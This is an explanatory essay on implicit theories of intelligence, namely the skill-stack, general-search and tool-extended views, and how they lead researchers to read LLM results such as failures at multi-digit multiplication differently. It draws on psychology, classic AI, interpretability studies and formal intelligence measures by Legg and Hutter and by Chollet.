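# Researchers' implicit theories of intelligence and their disagreements about AI progress

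## What an implicit theory of intelligence is

An implicit theory of intelligence is a person's unstated model of what intelligence is. It affects whom they call clever and, if they build or test machines, which tests they choose and how they explain a machine's failures. The term comes from psychology, where Robert Sternberg and colleagues were studying such models by about 1980. The concept is useful for thinking about artificial intelligence (AI) because experts in that field often disagree about how much progress the same result represents.

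Many of those results now come from large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and developers usually train it further to follow instructions and reason. LLMs have settled some of Paul Erdős's conjectures and produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Yet Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) call them "notoriously unreliable at arithmetic" in *Close enough?*. How much this unreliability matters depends on what one thinks the mathematical results are evidence of, which in turn depends on what one takes intelligence to be.

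### Where the idea comes from

Sternberg (1985), in *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom*, distinguished implicit theories from explicit ones. Psychologists and other scientists construct explicit theories, such as Charles Spearman's and Jean Piaget's, and test them against how people perform on mental tasks. Implicit theories already exist in people's heads, so researchers have to discover them rather than invent them, using what people communicate about what they think intelligence is as data.

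The simplest way to discover someone's implicit theory of intelligence is to ask them. In 1921 the editors of the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked experts what intelligence is and got 14 answers. Lewis Terman defined it as "the ability to carry on abstract thinking", and Rudolf Pintner as the ability to adapt to relatively new situations in life. These definitions lead to different tests. An examiner who agreed with Terman could reuse a good set of logic problems for years, while one who agreed with Pintner would need new problems once the candidates had seen the old ones.

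Sternberg, Conway, Ketron and Bernstein took a more systematic approach in a study published in 1981. Sternberg (1980) had described its three experiments the year before in a technical report, *People's Conceptions of Intelligence*. The researchers first asked people studying in a college library, entering a supermarket or waiting for trains to list behaviours typical of intelligence, academic intelligence, everyday intelligence or unintelligence. Experts and a new group of laypeople then rated those behaviours, for instance on how characteristic each was of an ideally intelligent person. The laypeople also rated themselves and took an IQ test. In the last experiment, laypeople read descriptions of fictitious people and judged how intelligent each one was.

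The team ran the ratings through factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items people rate alike, and got three groupings for the laypeople: practical problem-solving ability (reasoning logically, seeing all aspects of a problem), verbal ability (speaking clearly, conversing well) and social competence (accepting others for what they are, admitting mistakes). *Exploring the Prototypical Definitions of Intelligent Engineers* (Buckley, Hyland and colleagues, 2021) lists the experts' groupings as verbal intelligence, problem-solving ability and practical intelligence. The problem-solving and verbal groupings look much like fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised intelligence (using knowledge one already has), which psychologists had already distinguished.

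People also used these conceptions to judge the fictitious people and themselves. Those whose self-descriptions were closer to the ideal tended to score higher on the IQ test.

Experts and laypeople gave similar answers, so the study offers little evidence that experts split into camps over what intelligence is. But they agreed on a list of typical behaviours, not on what produces them. Two people can both list reasoning and fluent speech while one thinks a single ability produces both and the other thinks they are separate skills. This difference seldom matters in practice when judging people, but it matters immediately when judging a machine that proves theorems and gets multiplication wrong. The list also varies by culture. The review *human abilities* describes Confucian thought as putting benevolence and doing what is right at the centre of intelligence, and neither has an obvious place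 in an IQ test.

For the 1985 paper, Sternberg asked professors of art, business, philosophy and physics to rate how well various behaviours described an ideally intelligent person in their own field. Professors in the same field agreed closely. Because each field rated a different list, the results cannot show whether physicists and philosophers disagree, but they suggest that a profession can share a consistent picture of intelligence that nobody in it has spelled out. Sternberg also held that scientists' explicit theories derive in part from their implicit ones. If that is right, the implicit theories of a laboratory's researchers are worth studying as well as its official definition of intelligence.

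The psychologist Carol Dweck made the same phrase famous in another sense. *Implicit Theories and Their Role in Judgments and Reactions* (Dweck, Chiu and Hong, 1995) uses it for beliefs about whether a person's intelligence is fixed or can grow. Such beliefs don't specify what intelligence consists of.

### Inferring a theory from a researcher's choices

AI researchers rarely answer questionnaires about what they consider intelligent, so we have to infer their implicit theories from their work. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) argue that assumptions about intelligence show in researchers' methods and in how they interpret results, even when nobody has stated those assumptions. They place the field on a spectrum from belief in one universal capacity to belief in many.

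A researcher's implicit theory of intelligence can show in how they test AI systems. Researchers compare systems mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Someone who averages a system's scores in law, medicine and mathematics assumes that the three have enough in common for the average to mean something, which a researcher who insists on reporting them separately may doubt. Explanations of failure often reveal more about a researcher's theory. When GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, did badly at long-term planning, Bubeck and colleagues wrote of missing components that engineers might supply with further training. According to Oldenburg and colleagues, other researchers take failures like these as signs that statistical pattern-matching is the wrong kind of process altogether. Researchers also differ on what would count as success. Some look for competence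 across every domain, while others want a correct account of how people do one particular thing, such as working out what someone else is trying to achieve.

These inferences can easily be wrong. A researcher may believe in one universal process and still test skill by skill because no universal measure works yet, a combination that Oldenburg and colleagues explicitly allow for. Or the researcher may use a benchmark because reviewers expect it. The reasoning is also circular if the only evidence for someone's theory is the reaction to a failure that the theory is meant to explain. The explanation has some force when one infers the theory from one set of choices, or better, from the person's own words, and it also fits a different set of choices.

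### Observation depends on theory, but not hopelessly

Philosophers of science have a general version of this point. Norwood Russell Hanson wrote in 1958 that seeing is a "theory-laden" undertaking, and Thomas Kuhn wrote in 1962 that what people see depends both on what they look at and on what earlier experience has taught them to see. Evolving Thoughts' *Disambiguating the Theory-Dependence of Observation thesis (TDOT)* (2011), a blog post that quotes both, fairly criticizes the claim as vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) gives the more definite example of a thermometer, whose reading supports a claim about a patient's temperature only if certain theoretical claims about thermometers are true, whether or not the nurse has ever thought about them. A benchmark score also depends on background claims, such as the claim that the tasks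 require the ability the benchmark is named for.

The theory behind an observation need not be the theory under test, so it doesn't follow that everyone is entitled to their own reading. Kosso (1998), in *Observation*, suggests that this independence can keep a test from being circular.

The Stanford entry gives a good example of this. Ernest Rutherford's and Hans Pettersson's laboratories both tested whether certain elements gave off charged particles under radioactive bombardment, using assistants who watched a screen for faint flashes. Pettersson's assistants reported flashes from silicon and several other elements, but Rutherford's did not. James Chadwick, a colleague of Rutherford's, went to Pettersson's laboratory and, without telling the assistants, alternated the normal set-up with one in which no particle could reach the screen. The assistants reported flashes at nearly the same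 rate in both. Chadwick could run this check without settling whether silicon disintegrates, and Pettersson's side could hardly object to it.

### One failure, three readings

For example, suppose an LLM multiplies two-digit numbers correctly but gets nearly every product of two seven-digit numbers wrong, and then gets them right once its developers connect it to a calculator. The connection is part of the model's harness, the software around a model that passes it information, stores its notes and carries out its actions.

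Real models behave somewhat like this. Bolton and colleagues tested five small models without tools. Qwen3.5-2B, the one they studied most closely, got 66.6% of products right when neither number had more than two digits, and 26.5% when both had three. They did not test the strongest models, and they note that commercial systems often use a tool for large calculations. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, tested larger models, including some from Google, OpenAI and xAI. They scored each problem's difficulty by multiplying its total number of digits by its number of non-zero digits, and found that accuracy was often near zero once the score passed 100. Two seven-digit numbers with no zeros have a score of 14 × 14, or 196.

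Balter and colleagues also ran a check roughly like Chadwick's. They tested perception separately to see whether the models were misreading the numbers, especially in images or audio. The models identified the numbers more than 99% of the time even where their multiplication had collapsed, so misreading is not the main problem, whatever one believes about intelligence.

The possibility that the model has the right procedure but makes occasional errors is harder to rule out. The distinction between competence (what a system can do) and performance (what it does under particular test conditions) is useful here. If each step fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of getting *N* steps right is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which Balter and colleagues use as a simple model of the errors. If *p* is 5%, two-digit multiplication, which takes four single-digit products, comes out right 81% of the time.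 Seven-digit multiplication takes 49 products and comes out right only 8% of the time, even without counting the additions and carries. A collapse on long numbers is therefore what one would expect from a system that has the method but sometimes makes errors in applying it.

Results also depend on test conditions. Bolton and colleagues allowed at most ten tokens (short chunks of text) per answer, too few to write out any working, and Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were still off by only 1.1% on average. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that models did very poorly at multiplication without extended reasoning and better with it, but that they then used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single calculation.

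People can accept all of this and still disagree about what the invented model's failure means. Three views of intelligence, simplified for analysis, are enough to show how. Many researchers mix these views, and a researcher need not fit any of them.

On the skill-stack view, intelligence is many separate skills, each acquired more or less on its own. The example is then not very puzzling, because the model has learned short multiplication and how to use a calculator but hasn't learned long multiplication. Someone who holds this view would want to know about transfer, meaning improvement at one task that carries over to a different task. One test would be to train the model on seven-digit products until it gets them right, then try it on long division. Little or no improvement in division would suggest that the skills are separate, while a large improvement would be harder to explain on the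 skill-stack view.

The general-search view holds that intelligence is one general ability to find or learn solutions to new problems. On this view, success with the calculator is weak evidence of intelligence, because the calculator's designer had already solved the problem. Success on two-digit numbers may be weak evidence too, because there are only 8,100 ordered pairs of them and a model could have memorised the products. The natural next test is to make up a new rule for combining digits, show the model a few worked examples, give it as much room for working as it can use, and then try it on longer numbers than any it has seen. If the model finds the rule and applies it, its failure on seven-digit multiplication looks more like carelessness. If it can't, even a perfect multiplication score would not be very impressive.

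On the tool-extended view, intelligence belongs to the whole system of mind, memory aids and tools, so a model and its calculator together can multiply seven-digit numbers, much as an accountant with a spreadsheet can. The open question is how well the parts work together. One could test this with a long, mixed job in which nobody tells the model when to calculate and the calculator is occasionally wrong, counting how often the model uses the calculator when it should, copies the numbers correctly and catches bad results. The test is needed because access to a calculator doesn't always help. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) reports a case in which a model got all 1,000 large multiplication problems wrong on its own and still got every one wrong with a calculator. The calculator could compute the products, so the model either failed to use it properly or failed to carry its output into the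 answer.

A calculator is an awkward example, though, because it does the task in question itself. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) used a tool closer to a notepad, a memory that the model could write to and read back from. After training on numbers of up to ten digits, Mamba models, which keep a compact running summary of what they have read, stayed highly accurate when they multiplied numbers of up to 1,000 digits by one- or two-digit numbers. This is generalisation, which the survey in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) described to researchers as "successfully handling new types of data and situations". On addition, training without the tool produced little or no generalisation.

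A notepad cannot multiply, so the procedure must have been in the model. Someone with the general-search view therefore cannot dismiss this result as easily as the calculator result. They can still say that the training examples demonstrated the method, so the model did not have to find it. Someone who believes in separate skills can count multiplication as one skill, learned very thoroughly. But it is harder to maintain that a network that fails to multiply long numbers without a notepad must be incapable of learning how.

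## Intelligence as a collection of separate skills

The best-known defenders of the skill-stack view were mostly trying to explain people, though the view can seem to belittle machines because it lets one dismiss any success as just another skill. They thought minds work so well because they are made of separate parts. They disagreed about what those parts are, which affects how to interpret a failure.

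### Minds with many mechanisms

Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, came to this view partly by building a robot. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) describes how Minsky, Seymour Papert and their students worked in the late 1960s on a machine with a camera and a mechanical hand that copied structures of children's blocks. The robot could rarely make out an object's shape from vision alone, and also needed knowledge of which objects were likely to be there. Minsky recalled that "no single method ever worked well by itself". Minsky and Papert found that even seeing and grasping involved too many subtasks for the kind of problem solver that Allen Newell, another pioneer of AI, had proposed in 1962. Newell had written that it should be "a single personality" that carries one context wherever it goes.

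Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* (1986) applied the same lesson to people. Its "agents" are processes about as simple as a computer subroutine, and groups of them can do things that none could do alone. In the section *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, Minsky asks what magical trick makes us intelligent and answers that "there is no trick". He thought people are clever because they have many different methods, most of them imperfect, and that no single principle explains them all.

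Much of Minsky's argument is about how people cope with failure. He thinks people can go their whole lives without putting a fork in an eye because, when one method fails, they have another, an earlier version of the same one, or a different way of looking at the problem. On this view, a system that collapses when one thing goes wrong has too few alternatives. Singh notes that few people have tried to implement much of the theory, so it is hard to know whether a machine built this way would be as robust as Minsky expected.

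The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a more precise claim about a smaller part of the mind. *The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1983) defended a version of faculty psychology, the view that explaining mental life requires many fundamentally different kinds of mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* lists nine features of the mechanisms Fodor called modules, including domain specificity (a module handles one kind of input), mandatory operation (one can't decide to switch it off) and informational encapsulation (it has no access to most of what the person knows). Because of encapsulation, two lines in an optical illusion can still look unequal after you have measured them and found them equal. The part of vision that judges length has no access to the measurement.

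Fodor applied this to perception and language but denied that central thought, such as reasoning and deciding what to believe, is modular. Almost anything a person knows can bear on a belief. A juror weighing an alibi may need to know how long paint takes to dry, and a mechanism cut off from general knowledge could not make the connection. Fodor was pessimistic about a science of these central systems. His account only partly supports the skill-stack view, since it implies that proving theorems and planning projects are non-modular.

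The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby did not accept that limit. In *From Function to Structure* (1995), they looked for specialised circuits in central processes too. They had set out the evolutionary argument in a primer, *Evolutionary Psychology* (1993). Dung is food for a fly's larvae but a source of disease for people, so its smell should attract flies and repel people. Nothing in the environment specifies which response is right. Natural selection determined the response by keeping circuits that solved recurring problems and helped their owners reproduce, and over time a great many accumulated. Cosmides and Tooby agree with William James that people are more flexible than other animals because they have more instincts, not fewer.

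Researchers who see intelligence as a collection of separate skills also deny that learning is a single thing. *Evolutionary psychology and the brain* (Duchaine, Cosmides and Tooby, 2001) quotes the comparison that assuming a general-purpose learning process is like assuming a general-purpose sensory organ. It cites Gallistel's analyses of learning in desert ants, bees and pigeons, which found that the animals use a different specialised computation for each problem.

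This argument is more convincing for avoiding disease than for algebra. Hunter-gatherers didn't do algebra or drive cars, and Cosmides and Tooby treat such abilities as by-products of circuits that evolved for something else. But if those circuits also work on problems so unlike the ones they evolved to solve, it is less clear which abilities we should expect specialised circuits to lack.

### Knowledge as the source of competence

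Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, who worked on programs rather than brains, emphasized facts and rules of thumb. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), they defined intelligence as the power to find an adequate solution quickly in what looks like an immense space of possibilities. Someone with the general-search view could accept that definition, but Lenat and Feigenbaum added that a system is highly competent "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear".

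Their best example is Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For the formula C20H43N, it started with 42,867,912 conceivable structures. Rules about how many bonds each atom forms cut these to 14,715,814, and rules of thumb for reading a mass spectrum cut them to 1,284,792. The first principles of chemistry, which are much more general, removed only 16% of what was left. Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance (how the nuclei in a sample respond to a magnetic field) then reduced more than a million candidates to one. The comparison understates the value of general principles a little, because the resonance rules use a new measurement of the sample, and some of the narrowing must come from that data rather than from knowing how to read it. Still, with only one candidate left, Dendral had little need for a clever search method.

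Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that 50 to 1,000 if-then rules were enough for competence at many useful tasks, and that about as many again would cover most of the rare cases. When a program made a mistake, an expert corrected it, and these corrections supplied most of the rules that nobody had written down. These expert systems were brittle outside their subjects, so Lenat and Feigenbaum also proposed the Breadth Hypothesis, that in unexpected situations a problem solver has to fall back on more general knowledge or on analogies with distant subjects. For example, an engineer with an unfamiliar circuit might compare the problem to finding leaks in a water pipe.

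They did not think this required a new kind of reasoning, because they saw reasoning strategies as "just pieces of knowledge". That makes their position hard to refute. If a good search method counts as knowledge, then a system that solves new problems mainly by searching also supports the claim that knowledge is what matters. The word "specific" makes the claim testable, because it predicts that general methods alone will not get a system very far.

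### Services and components

Eric Drexler applied a similar idea to the future of AI as a whole. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed thinking about AI as services, such as translation or engineering design. Many researchers instead aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental tasks, and often picture it as one mind-like agent. In Drexler's account, complex services combine specialised ones, and some services only coordinate others. As developers automate more of AI research, they can add new services faster, until there is one for nearly every task. Drexler called this Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). In slides from January 2019, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he wrote that comprehensiveness in CAIS fills the role of generality in AGI.

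Drexler also separated learning from competence. A perfectly general learning method could learn any skill, but a system using it would still lack the skills it hadn't had the time and data to learn. A narrow service can also need broad knowledge. For example, a translator only has to turn one text into another, but does this better with some knowledge of history and chemistry.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, divided the work differently in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), which proposed a system with six modules: perception, a world model that predicts what will happen next, short-term memory, a cost module that rates outcomes, an actor that proposes actions, and a configurator that prepares the other modules for the task. In a 2025 talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he still wanted separate abilities, including world models, memory, planning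 and reasoning. He also rejected the term AGI, arguing that "human intelligence is actually quite specialized".

These modules differ from skills such as translation, because the same world model would serve every task. Fodor called such faculties horizontal. Memory is an example, since people use it whatever the subject. Some evidence suggests that researchers can build a world model separately and then reuse it. According to an abstract that Language Log reproduces, V-JEPA 2's developers trained a model on internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot video. They then used it to plan a modest task, picking up and placing objects with robot arms in two laboratories, without training it for that task or collecting any data from those robots.

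### A profile of ten abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) turned the idea of separate abilities into a scoring system. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its mental skills, and write that human cognition "is not a monolithic capability". Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from about a century of statistical work on human test scores. That theory also includes general intelligence, which it divides into broad abilities and then narrow ones, so using it doesn't commit anyone to the strict skill-stack view.

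The scoring gives each of ten broad abilities 10 percentage points and divides those among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 each for deduction and for working out what other people know, and 1 each for planning and adaptation. In a typical adaptation test, the subject sorts cards by an unstated rule, using only feedback on whether each choice was right. GPT-5 got 7 of the 10 reasoning points, losing 2 on induction and the 1 for adaptation. Because there is no fixed dataset, people grade a system by hand against task descriptions, using the best tests available. Hendrycks and colleagues advise them to rephrase questions in case developers have trained on the originals.

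They published profiles for two OpenAI models:

| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
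| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the 57% score only describes AI in 2025. The differences between the rows are more useful than the total. At least 12 of the 30 points that separate the models come from handling images and sound, which GPT-4 could not do at all in these tests. The newer model got full marks in mathematics but still scored zero on long-term memory storage, which includes recalling what a user mentioned the day before. This gap is what one would expect if the abilities were fairly separate, but knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning all improved, and two models are too few to show whether such abilities tend to rise together.

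Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest component limits its horsepower. But they score models by adding up points, which lets strong abilities make up for weak ones. If each model were scored by its weakest ability instead, both would get 0% and the scores would show no progress. They acknowledge that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the score for each ability.

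They also warn of "capability contortions", in which a strength hides a weakness. Developers can put an entire codebase into a model's working memory to make up for its inability to remember, but this is expensive and does not scale to work that takes weeks. Someone who holds the tool-extended view would probably object to the word "contortions", at least where the workaround is an external search tool.

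### Narrow rules inside language models

Researchers can also look inside a model to see whether it uses one method or many. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) did this for four LLMs with no special training in arithmetic (two versions of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J). They used short problems such as 226 − 68, with operands and answers small enough for the model to process each as a single unit.

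The researchers identified the components that mattered by running a model on one problem, replacing a single component's activity with its activity from a different problem, and measuring how much the answer changed. In Llama3-8B, these components accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these problems. Within the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough. One of these neurons responded strongly to subtraction problems with results between 150 and 180 and slightly raised the probability of answers in that range. For 226 − 68, many neurons with small effects like this one together make 158 the most likely answer.

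Nikankin and colleagues classed 91% of the most important neurons as following simple rules of this kind, and called the collection a "bag of heuristics". The model had neither memorised every answer nor learned anything like the column method taught in school. The idea is similar to Lenat and Feigenbaum's, except that the model learned its rules in training and theirs were to be written by people.

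The result is easy to overstate, because the researchers selected problems that the models already got right and the models could not write out their working. A system made of narrow parts can also be general. Minsky described a mind made of mindless agents, and the circuits in an ordinary calculator, though simpler than any of these neurons, together carry out a general procedure. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, and the rest were shared with other operations.

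Kantamneni and Tegmark later found more order when they re-examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with a newer Llama model, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). They found that the models represent numbers as points on a helix, a coil that encodes both a number's size and its position in repeating cycles such as the last digit. They proposed that the models add two numbers by combining their rotations, much as one adds hours on a clock. This is closer to a single method, though individual neurons may carry it out through many narrow responses.

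Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by two parallel routes, one that approximated the sum and one that computed its last digit. Part of the last-digit route was also active in quite different texts, such as when the model predicted a year in a journal citation. So a rule that computes something narrow can still be useful in many contexts.

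### What failures mean if skills are separate

If a system acquires each skill separately, failing a task shows little except that some skill the task needs is missing or weak. Developers can add or improve that skill without changing the rest of the system, as Feigenbaum's experts did when they added a rule. Success on one test is poor evidence about another unless both require some of the same skills. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for memory storage, and on this view neither score would be evidence about the other skill.

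Hardly anyone discussed here is that strict, and the size of the parts matters a great deal. A missing rule in Dendral might spoil the analysis of a few molecules, while a missing world model would cause trouble in every task that involves physical objects. An apparently trivial mistake could therefore reveal a large gap, and one local repair could have wide effects. One way to tell whether a gap is small or large is to fix one failure and see which others disappear.

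Believing that intelligence has separate parts also doesn't make someone optimistic or pessimistic about fixing them. Oldenburg and colleagues associate treating failures as engineering problems with belief in a single universal capacity. But Lenat and Feigenbaum thought intelligence required a great many separate pieces of knowledge, and they regarded most failures as routine engineering problems. LeCun also thinks in terms of components, but holds that making LLMs bigger will not supply the missing ones. People who share the skill-stack view can disagree about how many parts are missing and how hard each would be to build, and therefore about how far away AGI is.

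### One training method, many skills

In 1987, adding each new skill to an expert system took more work from experts. Now developers train one network, mostly to predict text, and it learns to translate, write programs and do arithmetic. Drexler expected specialised systems to provide these services and did not anticipate that a single model would offer so many. Anyone who thinks skills are separate has to explain why one network learns so many of them together.

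The best reply is that one process can build many different things. Cosmides and Tooby's whole case depends on this, because they argue that natural selection, a single process, produced separate circuits for recognising faces, choosing food and navigating. Training could likewise produce many separate skills because the text is varied. The arithmetic neurons are a small example, since ordinary training on text produced rules as narrow as the one for results between 150 and 180.

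This is a good answer to anyone who infers a single ability from a single training method. It is worse at explaining success on problems unlike anything in the training data, where learned skills would have to combine in new ways. The process that produces the skills is also still general. Drexler's slides describe automated service development as general intelligence, and someone with the general-search view could reasonably reply that this is what they meant.

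Transfer experiments, such as training a model on long multiplication and testing it on long division, could make the dispute more concrete if researchers also looked inside the model. If skills share parts, training on one should improve another when researchers can find a mechanism that both use, as with addition and journal dates. Disabling that mechanism should then reduce the improvement. Improvement across many skills that share no such mechanism would be much harder to reconcile with the skill-stack view.

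## Intelligence as one general ability to search and learn

Allen Newell, whose "single personality" problem solver Minsky and Papert found too simple for stacking blocks, began writing problem-solving programs with Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw in the mid-1950s. The best known is the General Problem Solver (GPS), from about 1957. People first had to describe a problem to GPS as a starting point, a goal and a set of permitted moves. GPS then used the same method for every problem, called means-ends analysis. It looked for a difference between the current state and the goal, made a move that reduces that kind of difference, and compared again.

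### Search with a sense of direction

In one small logic problem, GPS has to turn "*R*, and if not *P* then *Q*" into "*Q* or *P*, and *R*". The formulas have *R* at opposite ends, so GPS first applies a rule that swaps the two sides of an "and". The other half still has an "if … then" where the goal has an "or". GPS considers a rule for rewriting an "or", but it would first have to remove the "if … then". The trace in *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* shows GPS rejecting this subgoal as no easier than an earlier one. GPS then uses another rule to turn "if not *P* then *Q*" into "*P* or *Q*", and swapping *P* and *Q* completes the proof.

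The same loop would work for a puzzle unrelated to logic. But people had to give GPS the rules and specify which differences each rule could reduce.

Newell and Simon (1976), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, generalised from two decades of such programs. In their account, a problem consists of a test that recognises a solution and a generator that produces candidates. Their heuristic search hypothesis is that an intelligent system solves problems by "generating and progressively modifying symbol structures until it produces a solution structure". A symbol structure is an expression such as a formula or a description of a chess position. No real system has time to search everywhere, so it uses rules of thumb, or heuristics, to decide where to look.

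One could solve *AX* + *B* = *CX* + *D* by trying numbers until one fits. It is better to subtract *CX* from both sides, then *B*, and then divide by *A* − *C*. This takes three moves and no wrong turns, so it hardly looks like search, but Newell and Simon counted it as search. They concluded that search is fundamental to intelligence but that the amount of search does not measure intelligence. Chess programs of the time sometimes examined a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom examined more than a hundred.

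Newell and Simon held a qualified version of the view that intelligence is a single ability. They thought there was a general process of extracting information from a problem and using it to decide what to do next, but they denied that there was any "intelligence principle" and thought that master-level chess might require around 50,000 stored patterns.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

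Means-ends analysis is a method, so it doesn't provide a way to tell which of two systems is more intelligent. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a measure. They started from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) · *V*(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

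Here π is the agent, anything that chooses its next action based on what has happened so far. An environment, μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward the agent might receive next. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. The sum covers every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

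*K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment about one in a million. Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

One of their example environments is a game in which the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and gets a reward when it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one. If they are biased, an agent that keeps count will do better.

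The formula ranks Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, below a simple program that keeps a table of which action has brought a reward after each observation. Deep Blue scores very low because chess is only one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, while the simple program can exploit at least some pattern in a great many of them. The program would score higher still if it remembered further back, which helps in environments that reward an agent only for doing the opposite of what it did last time. Looking ahead also raises the score. For example, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward or climb for none, and only an agent that looks two steps ahead will regularly climb to get the larger reward of sliding down.

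The weights are the most controversial part. Legg and Hutter can't weight infinitely many environments equally, and they want to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

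The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language. Changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, and Legg and Hutter expect that number to be small for any reasonable language. But the weights are exponential, so a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million, and the choice of language could affect which of two agents scores higher. No program can compute *K* exactly, which is why Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe building a practical test as "not straightforward".

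### Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

Universal intelligence depends only on how much reward an agent gets, so an agent can score well because its designer built in the right answers. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would not reward this. François Chollet, then at Google, argued that developers can "buy" almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is:

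*I* = average over tasks of [ω · θ · Σ *p*(*C*) · *GD* / (*P* + *E*)], summed over curricula *C*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *I* | The system's intelligence over a chosen set of tasks, called its scope |
| θ | The level of skill that counts as solving the task |
| ω | How much value one places on reaching that level |
| *C* | A curriculum, meaning one possible course of training that gets the system to that level |
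| *p*(*C*) | The probability of that curriculum |
| *GD* | Generalisation difficulty: the share of the solution still missing, given the system's starting state and the shortest program that does best on the training examples |
| *P* | Priors: the share of the solution already present in the system before training |
| *E* | Experience: the relevant new information the system receives in training, relative to the length of the solution |

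"The solution" is the shortest program that reaches the required skill, and the shares are shares of its length. (Chollet's prose describes *GD* as the part that the training program explains, but his equation measures the part it leaves unexplained.)

Suppose two systems learn an unfamiliar card game until each beats the same opponent in 60 games out of 100. Both start with *P* = 0.1 and face a generalisation difficulty of 0.4. The quick learner needs experience of 0.3, so its ratio is 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1. The slow learner needs 0.7, so its ratio is 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.5. If both always reach the required skill, the quick learner is twice as intelligent on this task, even though both end up with the same win rate.

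Experience depends on how much of the information a system sees is new to it, not simply on how many games it plays. Repeated information counts again only if the system failed to learn it the first time.

Now suppose the slow learner's developers write most of the strategy into it beforehand, raising *P* to 0.7 and cutting the experience it needs to 0.1. The denominator is still 0.8, but the system has much less of the solution left to work out. If *GD* falls to 0.1, the ratio is only 0.125, so the system's measured intelligence is a quarter of what it was, even though it learns the game much sooner.

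Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system, because they depend on the same uncomputable program lengths as Legg and Hutter's formula. In practice, Chollet advises comparing systems with similar built-in knowledge, on the same tasks and at the same level of skill, to see which needs less experience. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, expresses doubt that everything people mean by intelligence can be reduced to this kind of efficiency, but accepts that the efficiency is a sign of intelligence. This assessment seems about right, and Chollet did not present the formula as the one true definition.

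### How general a general ability can be

Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all possible intelligences. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and climb well, which suggests a general fitness, but even the fittest person could not survive on Venus. He argues that human thinking is similarly specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a crude rule of always going to the farthest point. They also navigate well in two dimensions but can hardly do so in four.

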